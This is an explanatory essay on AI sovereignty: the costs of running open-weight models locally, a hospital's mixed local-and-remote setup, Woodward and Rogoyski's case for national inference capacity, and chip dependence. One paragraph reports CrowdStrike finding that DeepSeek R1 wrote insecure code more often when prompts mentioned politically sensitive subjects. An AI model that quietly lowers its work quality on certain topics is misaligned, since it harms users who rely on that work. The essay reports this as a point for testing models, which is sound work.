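The delay from using distant servers usually matters little. A model that writes 50 tokens a second needs six seconds for a 300-token summary, so another tenth of a second is barely noticeable. An AI agent that makes 40 requests one after another would lose about four seconds. Only live conversation, such as interpreting between a doctor and a patient, would clearly benefit from nearby servers.

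The cost of the open-weight option depends on the model. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. They also estimate that a cluster of 100,000 such chips costs $3–5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts, which works out at $30,000–50,000 and 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 64 chips would cost around $2–3 million and need roughly 80 to 115 kilowatts, though a small buyer would probably pay more. A smaller model that fits on eight chips would cost about $240,000–400,000, and a hospital's emergency generator could more easily keep it running.

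If the hospital ran its own model, it would be responsible for security updates, passwords and backups, and hospitals are frequent victims of ransomware. Patient data in an exposed database would be no safer on the hospital's own servers than in Hangzhou. The hospital would also have to test the model's quality. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote insecure code more often when a request mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. In one test, mentioning Tibet raised the share of insecure code from 19% to 27%. CrowdStrike sells security products and didn't show that anybody had intended this. Faults in code don't mean that a model will give bad medical advice, but the hospital should check how it handles local place names, languages and politics.

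The hospital's best choice is probably to combine local and remote models. It could run a modest open-weight model at two of its sites for summaries and translations, which staff need every day and which contain the most patient data. Doctors could send difficult diagnostic questions to a remote frontier model after removing names, dates and other identifying details, though a rare disease in a small town may still identify the patient. If the cables failed, doctors would lose the frontier model but keep summaries and translations.

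Local inference is the least attractive option in this case. It would save the hospital a tenth of a second and keep records in the country, but the developer would have to expose its weights, and a government could still order the service to stop. The answer would change if the law forbade sending even anonymised records abroad, or if tests showed that open-weight models missed too many diagnoses. It would also change if the hospital couldn't hire anyone to maintain the machines, in which case a domestic cloud company could run the open-weight model for several hospitals.

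### Should countries run their own models?

Woodward and Rogoyski, technology specialists at the University of Surrey, make a similar argument about whole countries. They divide the world into "producer" states, in practice the United States and China, and "dependent" states. The producers control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. Everyone else relies on the business decisions of foreign companies and the export decisions of foreign governments.

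The June 2026 order showed how quickly access can end. Customers who reached Anthropic's models through large cloud companies lost them at the same time as everyone else, so buying through a different company would not have helped. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. European allies paid for their own system, Galileo, because the United States could deny others its GPS signal in a crisis.

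Most countries can't afford to copy that solution by training frontier models. The cost of a final training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020, and on that trend the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A dependent country can instead control inference. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national facility to run open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars to build. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language would cost less than $10 million.

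They advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states, and to keep an open-weight model as a fallback. Organisations should store the weights themselves, have enough chips to run them and regularly practise switching to the fallback. A copy on somebody else's website isn't a reliable fallback, because a government can shut down the website as easily as an API.

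The advice about two producer states is awkward to follow, because an organisation that doesn't run a Chinese open-weight model itself may have to use a Chinese service, with all the worries that DeepSeek raised.

Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that the fallback in their strategy provides a minimum level of capability and won't match the best closed models. British and American government testers found in July 2026 that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. K3 also failed to take full control in any of 41 tests based on recent browser flaws, while the leading closed models did so in about 20 on average. These tests measured attack skills, and the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards. The gap still matters to a country that needs to find its own security flaws before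 a better-equipped enemy does, though it may matter much less for work such as summarising medical records.

China and the United States could also make open-weight models a less dependable fallback. China might withhold future models, and in July the United States was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others publicly defended open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite in Washington. Both sides made security arguments, and both had commercial interests. Microsoft and Nvidia earn money when customers run almost any model, while OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the free ones.

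A country with its own data centre still depends on imported chips. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a review by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which found foreign partners in about 70% of national AI projects. Four-fifths of those partners were American. Such projects often shift a country's dependence from American cloud services to American hardware. That can still be an improvement, because installed chips keep working after an export ban, at least until they break or become outdated.

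The June order lasted less than three weeks and may never be repeated. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that they are generalising from a single case, but argue that governments tend to reuse a power once they have tried it. Anthropic seems to share the concern, since its prospectus warns investors that similar restrictions could return, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The prospectus also notes that in February the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the Defense Department called the company a supply-chain risk. A foreign hospital or ministry could reasonably conclude that a supplier's dispute with its own government might affect the supplier's customers too.

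Woodward and Rogoyski add that their cost figures are uncertain and that they wrote mainly about states and large corporations. A clinic or a small company can't negotiate with Washington or buy 64 chips. They recommend that countries with little money pay for software updates, password security and monitoring before they pay to train models, because most intruders still get in through ordinary weaknesses.
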